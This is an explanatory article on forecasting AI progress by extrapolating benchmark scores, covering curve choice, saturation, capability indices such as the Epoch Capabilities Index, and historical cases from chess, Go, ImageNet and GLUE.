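# Forecasting AI timelines by extrapolating benchmark trends

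## What does it mean to forecast AI by extrapolating benchmarks?

Forecasting AI by extrapolating benchmarks means collecting AI systems' scores on a standard test over several years, fitting a curve to them, and extending the curve to estimate when scores will reach a level that matters. That level might be 90% on a set of graduate-level science questions, or success at programming jobs that take a person a month. The method appeals to forecasters because most of the data is public and anyone can redo the calculations. The harder part is choosing the test, the systems and the curve, and justifying the level, and a finished chart tends to hide these choices.

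### Benchmarks, the frontier and saturation

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji et al., 2021) adds the condition that researchers have adopted the test as a shared way to compare methods. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) keeps that definition but replaces "methods" with "AI models". Neither definition mentions change over time. Benchmarks exist mainly to rank systems against each other, and forecasters put them to a second use when they combine scores from different years into a trend.

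A benchmark score is usually the share of tasks a system gets right. On MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam covering dozens of academic subjects, OpenAI's GPT-3 got about 44% in 2020, and by 2024 several systems were above 86%. These figures come from *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a 2026 review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues for the research organisation RAND.

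*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026), from the US standards institute NIST, distinguishes two things a benchmark score can measure. Benchmark accuracy is how well a system does on the benchmark's own questions, and generalized accuracy is how well it would do on the wider population of similar questions. Forecasters nearly always want generalized accuracy, which is less certain because the benchmark's questions are only a sample of that population. For right-or-wrong questions, its standard error (the typical size of the sampling error) is roughly $\sqrt{s(1-s)/n}$, where *s* is the score and *n* is the number of questions. A score of 50% on 100 questions therefore has a standard error of 5 percentage points.

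The frontier is the best result of any measured AI system up to a given date, so it includes only systems that set a record. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, scored 161.6 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single ability score that the research group Epoch AI builds from many benchmarks. Only two earlier systems had scored higher, but one of them, Claude Fable 5, had reached 162.5 in June, so Opus 5 is not a frontier point. Forecasters use the frontier rather than an average over all releases because they usually want to know when the first system will reach a milestone.

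A benchmark is saturated when the top scores are so close to the maximum that it no longer separates the best systems. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) defines saturation by two conditions, that the top systems are statistically indistinguishable and that they are near the benchmark's ceiling. If five systems all score 15%, only the first condition holds. The paper calls this stagnation, and a new kind of system may end it. Nearly half of 60 well-known benchmarks showed saturation by the paper's index, but that count is fairly uncertain. To keep huge test sets from looking almost free of noise, the researchers calculated errors as if each benchmark had only the square root of its real number of questions. When they used the full number, the ranking of benchmarks hardly changed, but only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same one of five saturation grades.

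Saturation leaves forecasters without new data. Epoch AI estimates that a benchmark usually lasts one to three years. After that, developers often stop publishing scores on it. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) found no reported MMLU result for GPT-5.6 or Claude Opus 5, though it cautions that developers can also drop a test because of cost or strategy.

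Some measures have no maximum. The best known is the time horizon, which gives ability as the length of the tasks a system can finish. Forecasters usually quote a doubling time for such measures. If a measure grows by a factor *g* in a year, its doubling time in years is $\ln 2/\ln g$.

### The method in five steps

1. Choose a measure.
2. Plot the frontier against the systems' release dates.
3. Fit a curve.
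4. Choose the level that stands for the milestone.
5. Solve for the date at which the curve reaches that level, and state the uncertainty.

Epoch AI's projection, based on data as of 1 September 2026, illustrates most of this. The measure is the ECI. The frontier consists of 13 "reasoning" models (systems that work through a problem at length before answering), from o1-mini in September 2024 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, each the best when it was released. The curve is a straight line that rises 14 points a year. Extended to 1 January 2027, it reaches a score of 170, with a 90% prediction interval of 166 to 176. Epoch AI calculated the interval by refitting the line to 500 resampled versions of the scores, then allowing for the scatter of individual systems around the line.

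Epoch AI names no milestone, so step four is missing. If somebody picked a score of 170, the trend line would reach it at New Year 2027. The upper edge of the interval crosses 170 in mid-August 2026, and the lower edge crosses it in about April 2027 if its slope stays the same. The window is roughly eight months wide, for a score less than eight points above the existing record. This is a rough reading, since the interval gives a range of scores for a given date, not a range of dates for a given score. Somebody would still have to explain what a system that scores 170 can do.

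The earlier steps also leave room for judgement. For example, *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) starts with time horizons at 80% success for 32 systems, keeps the ten with "gpt" in their names, fits a straight line to the logarithms of their time horizons and extends it to the end of 2030. This is fine as an illustration, but it shows the trend for one company's products rather than the frontier. One of the ten, gpt-oss-120b, was about seven ECI points behind the best system when it came out in August 2025, a gap equal to half a year of progress at Epoch AI's rate.

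A forecast also depends on which version of a benchmark it extrapolates. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) compares seven systems on the first and second versions of the time-horizon benchmark and finds a slope of 1.206 on a logarithmic scale, so a tenfold gap between two systems on the old version becomes about a sixteenfold gap on the new one. Progress therefore looks faster on the new version, even though the systems are the same. Seven systems is a small sample, and the 95% interval for the slope runs from 1.02 to 1.39. Still, Costa seems right to conclude that a forecast that gives a date is a claim about one version of a measurement, and that the forecaster should name the version.

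### Three dates from the same two points

Take a benchmark on which the best score was 20% a year ago and is 50% today. When will it reach 90%?

A straight line adds the same number of points every year. The score rose by 30 points in a year and has 40 to go, so reaching the target would take 40/30 of a year, or 16 months.

Exponential growth multiplies the score by the same factor every year. That factor was 50/20 = 2.5. Going from 50% to 90% requires a factor of 1.8, which takes $\ln 1.8/\ln 2.5 = 0.64$ years, a little under 8 months.

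On a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that levels off at a ceiling, the *odds* grow by the same factor every year. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure: 1 to 4 at a score of 20%, 1 to 1 at 50%, and 9 to 1 at 90%. The odds quadrupled last year as the score rose from 20% to 50%. They have to grow ninefold to reach 90%, which takes $\ln 9/\ln 4 = 1.58$ years, or 19 months.

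| Curve | What stays constant | Change in the past year | Change still needed | Time to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | Growth factor of the score | × 2.5 | × 1.8 | 8 months |
| Straight line | Points gained per year | + 30 | + 40 | 16 months |
| Logistic | Growth factor of the odds | × 4 | × 9 | 19 months |

All three curves pass exactly through both points, so we can't use the data to choose between them. The curves give three different dates, and the latest is more than twice as far off as the earliest.

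Outside knowledge helps in choosing between the curves. A share of tasks can't exceed 100%, but the exponential curve reaches 100% after nine months and 125% after a year, and the straight line passes the limit at 20 months. A logistic curve never does, and *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) offers a reason to expect that shape. When a benchmark is far too hard or far too easy for a system, extra ability barely changes the score. In between, the score rises roughly in line with ability. (The real limits may not be 0% and 100%, because random guessing earns 25% on four-option questions and faulty questions can hold the top score down.) A logistic curve is therefore a sensible default for a score with a maximum. An exponential is a more natural first try for a measure without one, such as a time horizon, though real data may not follow it.

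Waiting for more data only partly settles which curve is right. Six months from now, the exponential predicts 79%, the straight line 65% and the logistic curve 67%. A new result near 66% would be strong evidence against the exponential but would not distinguish between the other two, because the standard error on a 100-question benchmark is about 5 points. After a full year, the straight line and the logistic curve both predict exactly 80%. Their predictions diverge only after that, as they approach the target.

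The effect of changing the target score depends on the curve. Raising the target from 90% to 95% delays the exponential date by less than a month, the straight-line date by two months, and the logistic date by more than six. Noise in the scores also shifts the forecast. If the benchmark has 100 questions and the true scores were 24% and 45%, each about one standard error from the measured value, the logistic forecast for reaching 90% would go from 19 months to 30. If the true scores were 16% and 55%, it would fall to 13. Real forecasts use more than two points, which reduces this error, but forecasters still have to choose a curve.

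### How surveys and compute-based forecasts differ

A survey asks people for a date instead of extrapolating a trend. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that artificial general intelligence exists, and a median year of 2050 if so. The question defined the milestone as a system that beats 90th-percentile professionals at nearly all useful non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Surveys can ask about such a milestone directly, without using a benchmark as a proxy. But nobody can retrace how the experts got to 2050, and answers depend heavily on the wording. Sarma and colleagues cite a survey of AI researchers in which asking about the full automation of labour, instead of machines that outperform people at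 every task, moved the median by 69 years.

Compute-based forecasts also extrapolate trends, but in the inputs to AI, such as computation, rather than in benchmark scores. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, estimated how much computation it would take to train transformative AI (AI with an impact like that of the industrial revolution), partly by analogy with the human brain, and when someone could afford it. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), her median was 2052, with a 15% chance by 2036. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) attributes the late date mostly to her estimate that effective computing power, meaning raw computation adjusted for better algorithms, would grow 3.6-fold a year. It grew 10.7-fold a year, and rerunning a later version of the model with measured growth rates gives 2030. Forecasts of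 this kind require a guess about how much computation is enough, just as extrapolating benchmarks requires a guess about how high a score is enough.

### The two assumptions

The first assumption is that the trend continues. Sarma and colleagues list this as a basic limit of extrapolation, which can't foresee a breakthrough or a plateau. Ho and colleagues call their own three-year projection "naive" for a related reason: it takes no account of what drives the trend. The ECI has already supplied a case. Before reasoning models arrived, the frontier was rising by about 6 points a year. Anyone who had extended that older line would have dated a score of 162 to 2029, and Claude Fable 5 reached it in June 2026. (Epoch AI drew the boundary between the two trends afterwards, with the later data in hand. In late 2024 the break would have been much harder to see.)

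The second assumption is that a system reaching the chosen score will have the ability the forecaster attributes to it. Extrapolating a curve can give the date of a 90% score, but showing that a system with that score can do a scientist's job takes separate evidence. Ho and colleagues projected a score of 4.4 on their ability scale for October 2028. Because that number is hard to interpret on its own, they converted it into a time horizon of 17 weeks, with a 95% interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks. The time horizon is much easier to picture, but it still describes performance on tests and leaves open what such a system could do in an actual workplace.

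We can test the first assumption by checking whether each new frontier system scores close to the trend line. More scores on the same benchmark can't test the second, because a score could follow its curve exactly to 90% without the milestone arriving.

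## How was AI progress extrapolated before large language models?

Forecasters got their first long trend from chess. Tournament players already had numerical ratings, so once programs began entering tournaments, people could plot machines and humans on the same scale and estimate when the machines would catch up.

### Chess ratings and the 1997 match

The Elo rating turns the gap between two players into an expected result. If one player's rating is *x* points higher than the other's, that player should on average take this share of the points, according to Regan, in *Rating Computer Science Via Chess*:

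$$p = \frac{1}{1+10^{-x/400}}$$

A 200-point lead in Elo rating gives an expected score of just under 76%. The expected score follows a logistic curve, and a lead of $x$ points implies odds of $10^{x/400}$. A program that gains 50 points a year therefore multiplies its odds against an unchanging opponent by about 1.33 every year. The rating has no maximum, so a straight line is a reasonable first guess for its trend.

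Straight lines fit the growth of computer chess ratings fairly well. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) found a gain of around 50 points a year over four decades. A chart in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, by the roboticist Hans Moravec (1998), shows ratings rising from 800 in 1956 to over 2,700 in 1997, or about 46 points a year. ChessBase counted only games between leading programs and rated humans, and got roughly 30 points a year. *Historic trends in chess AI*, by AI Impacts, found that the top rating on the Swedish Chess Computer Association's list never jumped by more than ten years' worth of progress between 1984 and 2018. The most notable jump was four years' worth in 2008, when the association introduced faster computers just as a strong new program appeared.

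Faster hardware explains part of this regularity. Chess programs search through possible moves, and Grace cites an estimate that searching one level deeper takes about six times the speed. If speed doubles every two years, a sixfold increase takes a little over five years. An extra level added about 200 points to the ratings of weaker programs and perhaps 100 to those of stronger ones, so faster computers alone would add roughly 19 to 39 points a year. Grace's own estimate, which is very noisy, is that hardware accounted for about half of the progress.

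The earliest famous predictions were not extrapolations. In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted that a machine would beat the world chess champion within ten years. In 1968 John McCarthy, another founder, told the Scottish chess champion David Levy that a program would beat him within ten years. Levy bet £500 against it and won, with McCarthy and Donald Michie each taking half of the bet (Levy and Newborn, *The Levy Bet*, 1982).

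Later forecasters could use chess ratings. *Computer will defeat W.C. in Year X?* (Phelps and Whitley, 1993), an internet newsgroup discussion, lists several of their predicted dates for a computer beating the world champion, including an extrapolation by Levy and a poll of 43 computer scientists and strong players. In *Computer Chess*, a Dr. Dobb's article from about 1994, L. Stephen Coles fitted one line to the machines' ratings (rising 40 points a year) and another to those of the best humans (rising 2 points a year), then calculated when the lines would cross.

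| Forecaster | Made in | Basis | Year given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simon | 1957 | Judgement | 1967 |
| Levy | 1986 | Ratings from 1967 to 1985 | 1994 |
| Poll of 43 experts | 1989 | Judgement | About 2000 (median), 2005 (mean) |
| Robert Hyatt, chess programmer | 1993 | Judgement | 2010–2020 |
| Coles | About 1994 | Two fitted lines | 1997 |

In May 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ to 2½.

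The fitted lines did well, although the median expert was at least as accurate as Levy's curve. Individual judgements were much less reliable. Levy answered 2014 in the 1989 poll, twenty years later than his own extrapolation. Hyatt had moved his prediction from 2000 to a later date because his program kept misjudging one kind of pawn, a real weakness that mattered less than he expected.

Coles was also a bit lucky. He put the best program of the day at just over 2,550, well below his fitted line. Starting from that rating, the same slopes give a crossing around 2000. He also suggested that the real date might be 1994 because IBM was planning a much faster machine, but this adjustment made his forecast worse.

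There is also some doubt about what happened in 1997. Winning a six-game match doesn't prove that a machine is the stronger player, and Levy (1997) only placed Deep Blue among the world's top four. AI Impacts, in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess*, dates the year when the highest machine rating passed the highest human one to 2006. By that standard Coles was nine years early. (The Swedish list behind the later date covers programs on standard computers, which Deep Blue was not.)

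Forecasters predicted the date of Deep Blue's win much better than many people predicted its significance. Claude Shannon, writing about chess programs in 1949, hoped that work on chess would help researchers tackle more important problems, and many people saw skill at chess as a sign of general intelligence. But Deep Blue relied on chips that could only process chess moves. Moravec estimated that it was equivalent to a computer running at 3 million MIPS (millions of instructions per second) when playing chess, but only about 1,000 MIPS at anything else. Chess performance had followed the trend to the level forecasters chose, but the machine that reached it lacked the broader ability people had associated with that level.

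Coles predicted this too. His answer to what the win would mean for other areas of AI was "Sadly, not much", because brute-force search would not carry over to problems such as robotics. He added that chess had a ready-made linear scale, while speech, robotics and common-sense reasoning had nothing like it.

### Moravec's extrapolation from hardware

Moravec extrapolated computing power, which avoided the need for a scale of intelligence. He began with the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because robot vision programs did a similar job. The retina makes about a million detections of edges and motion, ten times a second. A program needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina would take a billion instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching it would take 100 million MIPS.

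He then extrapolated the trend in the price of computing. Computers had doubled in capacity every two years after World War II, and by the late 1990s the doubling time was closer to one year. If that trend continued, a machine costing about $1,000 would reach 100 million MIPS in the 2020s.

Errors in estimating the brain's computing power have little effect on this kind of forecast. With a doubling time of one year, a tenfold error moves the date by only 3.3 years. The choice of budget matters far more, as Moravec's own record shows. His *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004) describes how in 1974 he thought a project on the scale of the Apollo programme could provide the hardware in about ten years, for a few billion dollars. By the end of the 1970s he expected a supercomputer in about 20 years, and by the mid-1980s a $10,000 machine by 2020 or 2030. His estimate of the brain's power rose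 a hundredfold over the decades, but most of the delay came from no longer expecting anyone to pay billions. Going from a few billion dollars to $1,000 takes more than twenty doublings.

Moravec offered Deep Blue as a check on his estimate of the brain's computing power. Deep Blue had about 1/30 of that power, and he found it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brain to chess with an efficiency of 1/30. This is weak support for the estimate, since nobody had measured Kasparov's efficiency and many other values would have seemed just as plausible.

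The bigger gap is between having the hardware and having the programs. Moravec argued that AI performance tends to keep pace with the computers researchers can get. From 1960 to 1990 most researchers' computers ran at about 1 MIPS and progress was slow, while chess programmers had supercomputers and kept improving. In Hanson and Moravec (1998), the economist Robin Hanson asked why not fire most researchers and give the rest supercomputers, if the typical researcher's computer sets the pace. The challenge is fair, because hardware and research effort grew together and the trend can't be used to separate their effects. The hardware forecast held up well. A graphics card that sold for about $1,600 in 2022 could do roughly 80 trillion arithmetic operations a second, close to Moravec's 100 trillion instructions, although the units aren't quite the same.

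### Measured rates in six fields

In a 2013 report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Grace examined how fast algorithms had improved in six fields: logic problems, games, factoring, physics simulation, operations research (planning and scheduling problems) and machine learning. In most of them, the gains from better algorithms were 50 to 100% as large as the gains from better hardware.

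| Task | Measure | Rate of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | Elo rating | About 50 points a year |
| Go | Handicap stones | About 1 stone a year |
| Factoring | Digits in the largest number factored | About 5.5 digits a year |
| Boolean satisfiability (making a logical formula true) | Solver performance | 5–15% a year |
| Mixed integer programming (optimisation with whole numbers) | Speed on the same hardware | Roughly doubled each year |
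| Machine learning | Percentage accuracy | Steeply diminishing gains |

These rates can't be ranked, and whether progress is speeding up or slowing down depends on the unit. Grace gave the example of machine translation, where accuracy had been rising more slowly, but a percentage point gained at 90% arguably adds more to the software's usefulness than one gained at 30%. Grace also warned that measured rates probably overstate progress in the field, because people notice the problems that are improving quickly, and easily measured qualities may improve faster than the vaguer ones we care about.

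The machine-learning entry has proved the least accurate. Grace quoted the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who thought that software for vision and language tended to level off well below human ability, and cited Roger Moore's view that error rates for transcribing conversational speech were approaching a floor of 20 to 50%. Predicting a plateau is also extrapolation, and the prediction for speech failed within four years, when Microsoft researchers reached an error rate of 5.9% on a standard set of recorded phone calls in 2016.

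### Go

In Go, the weaker player can start with extra stones on the board, so the handicap needed for an even contest measures the gap between a program and a professional. Programs improved by an average of one stone a year, but the pace was uneven. In a series of challenge matches against strong young players, the record handicap fell from seventeen stones to thirteen in one year, and in another period it stayed the same for three years. From about 2000 to 2006, faster processors hardly helped, according to computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs*. Then programmers adopted a search method called UCT, which could run on many processors at once, and extra computing power became useful again.

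Forecasts based on the trend in computer Go varied with when they were made. *AlphaGo and AI Progress* (Brundage, 2016) reports that Hiroshi Yamashita extrapolated the trend in 2011 and expected superhuman Go in four years. Progress then slowed. By mid-2015 the best programs could sometimes beat professionals with a four-stone head start but lost with three. If they had improved by one stone a year, they would have reached equal terms in about 2019. Rémi Coulom, who wrote one of the best programs, had guessed it would take another decade.

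DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the European champion in October 2015 and Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, in March 2016. That was about three years earlier than the line from 2015 projected, and only slightly later than Yamashita's.

Brundage doubted that AlphaGo had broken the trend once its greater resources were taken into account. DeepMind had a team of 15 to 20 people, while earlier programs came from individuals or small groups. The largest version of AlphaGo ran on 1,920 ordinary processors and 280 graphics processors, while Brundage found no earlier program that used more than about 36 ordinary processors. The smallest version DeepMind reported would have been only slightly stronger than the best older programs. This seems right, but it doesn't vindicate the forecasts, because someone extrapolating in 2015 would have had to predict that a large company was about to spend far more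 on Go than anyone had before.

### ImageNet and the EFF's collection

In 2017 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, tried to collect trends like these in one place. Peter Eckersley, Yomna Nasser and colleagues built its AI Progress Measurement project as a public notebook of data and code. For each problem, such as recognising images, they listed one or more metrics, results from the research literature with their dates, and a human score where they could find one. The project mostly supplied data and charts, and left it to others to forecast dates from them.

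One of its best-known series was ImageNet, a yearly contest to sort photographs into 1,000 categories. An entry made five guesses per photograph and scored an error if none was right. The winners' error rate was 28.2% in 2010 and 25.8% in 2011. In 2012 Geoffrey Hinton's team got 15% with a neural network running on graphics processors. In an email that Grace quotes, the AI researcher Yann LeCun said everyone else was getting 25%. By 2015 the winning rate was 3.6%.

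The usual human benchmark, an error rate of 5.1%, came from a single researcher who had practised on the categories. A second person with less practice got about 12%. AI Impacts (2020) estimates that machines took three years to go from untrained to trained human level on this task. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) estimates that going from beginner to superhuman level in Go took them more than 30 years.

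A toy calculation, which assumes that the error rate falls by the same percentage each year, shows how wrong a forecast could have been. Extending the decline from 2010 to 2011 gives an error rate of 5.1% in 2029, whereas extending the decline from 2011 to 2012 gives 5.1% in late 2014, which is very close to what happened. A forecaster in 2011 had only the first two results, and adding the 2012 result moves the date about 15 years earlier.

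### GLUE, SuperGLUE and how long benchmarks last

Language benchmarks then began to saturate so quickly that forecasters had little time to establish a trend. When GLUE, a set of nine English language-understanding tasks, appeared in April 2018, the best system scored about 70. Humans, tested later, scored 87.1. Google's BERT reached 80.5 in October 2018, and by July 2019 the best system scored 88.4.

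SuperGLUE, a harder successor to GLUE, came out in May 2019. Its best baseline scored 71.5 and humans scored 89.8. Google's T5 reached 88.9 in October. A straight line or a logistic curve through the baseline and T5 scores would have passed the human level about two weeks later. Models took until January 2021 to close the remaining 0.9-point gap, so even the logistic curve was off by more than a year. Perhaps the practical ceiling was well below 100, or perhaps the easy improvements had run out.

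*Dynabench* (Kiela et al., 2021) compared how long AI systems took to reach human-level performance on popular benchmarks. They took about 18 years on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, about six on ImageNet, and about one on GLUE. The drop is large, but these are a few famous benchmarks, and the time also depends on how far below human level systems are when a benchmark is released. The paper also pointed out that systems with excellent scores still failed on simple examples written to challenge them, so a human-level score on GLUE did not prove general understanding. It proposed a benchmark that keeps changing, in which people write questions that fool the current best system but not other people. That would delay saturation, but it would also make trends harder to extrapolate, because scores from different years would be based on different questions.

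*Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (Ott et al., 2022) examined 3,765 benchmarks in vision and language. A large fraction had quickly approached saturation, and many others had never come into wide use, which leaves forecasters with few results to fit. The paper also found that progress often came in unforeseen bursts, like the one on ImageNet in 2012. A flat stretch in a benchmark's history was therefore poor evidence that scores would stay flat. Explicit forecasts of language-model scores began in 2021 and had to start from records like these.

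## How can test scores that stop at 100% be extrapolated?

Most language benchmarks are scored as percentages, which can't grow exponentially for long because they stop at 100%. The simplest solution is to fit a logistic curve. Forecasters have also tried fitting scores against variables other than time, and combining many benchmarks into one scale with no maximum.

### Logistic fits and the unknown ceiling

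On a logistic curve with ceiling $L$, the score $s$ at time $t$ is

$$s(t)=\frac{L}{1+e^{-k(t-t_0)}}$$

where $t_0$ is the date when the score is half the ceiling and $k$ sets how fast it rises. Rearranging gives

$$\ln\frac{s}{L-s}=k(t-t_0)$$

If scores follow a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100%, the log-odds of a correct answer follow a straight line over time. A forecaster can therefore convert each score to log-odds, fit a straight line, extend it, and convert the result back to a percentage. For example, scores of 20%, 50% and 80% become −1.39, 0 and 1.39, which are evenly spaced.

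At very low scores the odds are almost equal to the score, so a logistic curve starts out nearly exponential. A rise from 1% to 2% to 4% fits a logistic curve and an exponential about equally well. Ho and colleagues note that forecasting is especially hard before a benchmark reaches the steep part of its curve.

The ceiling causes trouble at the other end. Faulty questions can hold the top score below 100%, and usually nobody knows by how much. Take the earlier example of a score that rose from 20% to 50% in a year:

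| Assumed ceiling | Predicted score a year from now | Time until 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 80% | 19 months |
| 95% | 78% | 23 months |
| 92% | 77% | 30 months |
| 90% | 76% | Never |

All four curves pass through both known scores. On a 100-question benchmark, the standard error at 80% is 4 points, so next year's result would hardly help distinguish them. Forecasters can estimate the ceiling from scores alone only once the scores are close to it, which is too late for forecasting when they will reach 90%. Checking a sample of the questions for errors takes more work but gives an estimate of the ceiling much sooner.

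Assuming a low ceiling can also be a mistake. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.2* page gives that system, released in December 2025, a score of 32% on the second version of FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems. By late 2026 the best score was 100%. (A perfect score is awkward for the straight-line method, because its log-odds are infinite. Fitting the curve directly to the percentages avoids this.)

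Multiple-choice tests need a correction at the bottom too, because guessing earns points. In Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), the researchers dealt with both limits on one programming benchmark by rescaling:

$$s_{\text{adjusted}}=\max\left(0,\ \frac{s-\text{guessing rate}}{\text{ceiling}-\text{guessing rate}}\right)$$

With a guessing rate of 25% and a ceiling of 95%, a raw score of 60% rescales to 50%, the halfway point of the curve.

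### Fitting scores to compute or to general ability

Scores don't rise just because time passes. One alternative is to fit them to training compute, the amount of computation a developer uses to train a system. The curve is still logistic, but the log-odds now follow a straight line in the logarithm of compute $C$:

$$\ln\frac{s}{1-s}\approx\alpha+\beta\ln C$$

David Owen tested this in *How Predictable Is Language Model Benchmark Performance?* (2024) by extrapolating to systems with ten times as much compute. His predictions for the average score on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult language tasks, were off by about 6 percentage points, while the typical error for individual tasks was 18 points. Averaging helps because tasks that improve sooner than expected can offset ones that improve later, but an 18-point error is large for a forecast about one particular skill.

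Compute is also a flawed yardstick because some developers get much more out of it than others. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, replaced it with general ability. They collected the scores of 77 openly available systems on standard benchmarks and found the weighted combinations that best captured the differences between systems. A single combination, roughly an average of all the benchmarks, accounted for nearly 80% of the variation, and three accounted for about 97%. They then fitted the log-odds of success on a new task to a system's values on these three combinations.

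In their main test, they fitted the curves to 47 systems trained with no more compute than Llama 2 7B, a small system from Meta, and predicted the results of 30 larger ones. The test included tasks on which other researchers thought ability "emerged" suddenly with scale, such as unscrambling words. For arithmetic tasks they used a lower cutoff, because too many of the smaller systems were already close to perfect. Predictions based on general ability had much smaller errors than predictions based on compute. They also published their fitted formulas in May 2024 and found by September that the formulas worked well on systems released since then, including the far larger Llama 3.1 405B.

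They also used weaker systems to predict GPT-4's results on two tests of AI agents. This evidence is more limited because they held out only the top tenth of systems on each test.

To get a date from either approach, a forecaster still has to predict when somebody will train a system with that much compute, or when systems will reach that level of general ability. The measure of general ability can also hit a ceiling if the benchmarks behind it saturate. GPT-4 already scored 92% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that Ruan and colleagues used as one of their inputs.

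Later results have weakened the case for using training compute to predict ability. Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls about sixfold each year, although their estimates ranged from no reduction to fiftyfold. On their central estimate, better algorithms would raise ability by 0.3 units a year at constant compute, more than half of the frontier's total gain of 0.55. A curve fitted to one year's systems will therefore underestimate later systems trained with the same compute. Reasoning models made the underestimate worse, since part of their improvement comes from using more compute when they answer.

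Ho and colleagues' general ability score predicted time horizons better than the typical individual benchmark did. They fitted the score to the logarithm of the time horizon, using about 60% of the systems for which they had both. On the remaining systems, the score explained 85% of the variation, compared with a median of 62% for individual benchmarks. FrontierMath explained 97%, but with only about ten systems, that could easily be luck.

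### Joining benchmarks with item response theory

Ho and colleagues' ability score gets around saturation by combining easy and hard benchmarks. The method resembles item response theory, which Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, describe as a body of techniques for learning the ability of respondents and the difficulty of questions together. In a common version, the chance that system $i$ answers question $j$ correctly is

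$$P_{ij}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-a_j(\theta_i-b_j)}}$$

where $\theta_i$ is the system's ability, $b_j$ is the question's difficulty, and $a_j$ measures how sharply the question separates stronger systems from weaker ones. If ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50%. Chess ratings work in much the same way, with a question in place of the opponent.

Developers often publish only their overall scores, so Ho and colleagues applied the formula to whole benchmarks instead of single questions. Each system $m$ gets an ability $C_m$, and each benchmark $b$ gets a difficulty $D_b$ and a slope $\alpha_b$:

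$$\text{score}(m,b)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_b(C_m-D_b)}}$$

A benchmark with a shallow slope contains tasks of very mixed difficulty, so it can distinguish systems over a wide range of ability.

Overlapping results make it possible to compare systems that never took the same test. In this made-up example, the scores in brackets are inferred and both benchmarks have the same slope:

| System | Easy benchmark | Hard benchmark |
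|---|---|---|
| Old | 20% | (1.5%) |
| Middle | 80% | 20% |
| New | (96%) | 60% |

The middle system took both benchmarks, and its odds of answering correctly were 4 to 1 on the easy one and 1 to 4 on the hard one, so moving to the hard benchmark divides the odds by 16. The old system had odds of 1 to 4 on the easy benchmark, so it should have odds of 1 to 64 on the hard one, or about 1.5%. The new system had odds of 3 to 2 on the hard benchmark, which become 24 to 1 on the easy one, or 96%. On either benchmark, the new system's odds are 96 times the old system's.

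Epoch AI's data contain real chains of this kind. Llama 2 70B, from 2023, scored 70% on GSM8K. GPT-4o mini scored 91% on GSM8K and 7% on a mock version of the AIME, a hard school mathematics competition. o3-mini scored 77% on the same mock exam and 11% on FrontierMath, where GPT-5 reached 27% in 2025. Scores near 0% or 100% link benchmarks only weakly, so the index needs many overlapping systems, and benchmarks on which those systems score near the middle of the range.

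Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores from 179 systems on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible combinations. The fit works as follows:

1. Drop any system with results on three benchmarks or fewer.
2. Start with every ability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1.
3. Adjust them all together to minimise the squared gaps between predicted and actual scores, with a small penalty that discourages extreme values.
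4. Fix the scale by giving one benchmark, WinoGrande, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1.

The last step is necessary because the predictions stay the same if you add the same number to every ability and difficulty, or if you double them all and halve the slopes. For the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI chose a more convenient scale, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. On that scale, the frontier's gain of 0.55 units a year is about 13 points.

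The fit doesn't use release dates, so the fairly straight trend in the index is an empirical result. But its straightness depends on the logistic formula. Another formula could stretch some parts of the scale more than others, which might turn the straight line into a curve.

Splitting a benchmark into two similar halves could also change the result by doubling the benchmark's weight, even though the questions stayed the same. Ho and colleagues think they probably overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, on which few systems had yet done well. The strongest systems, in turn, have too few benchmarks at their level. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a summary of Anthropic's use of the index to look for acceleration, attributes the large error bars for Claude Mythos Preview to this shortage.

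A single overall score also hides specialisation. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 overall, 170 on mathematics and 164 on software. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored two points lower overall but three points higher on software. Three points is about two and a half months of progress at the recent rate, so a forecast about automated programming could shift by that much depending on which version of the index it uses.

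### The index as a forecasting tool

Ho and colleagues tested their method by fitting a line to the frontier as it stood in September 2024 and extending it for a year. The forecast was slightly too low. They chose that date as the hardest available test because reasoning models were just arriving, so the small error is encouraging. But this is only one test over one year, and the effect of an error in the slope grows with the length of the forecast.

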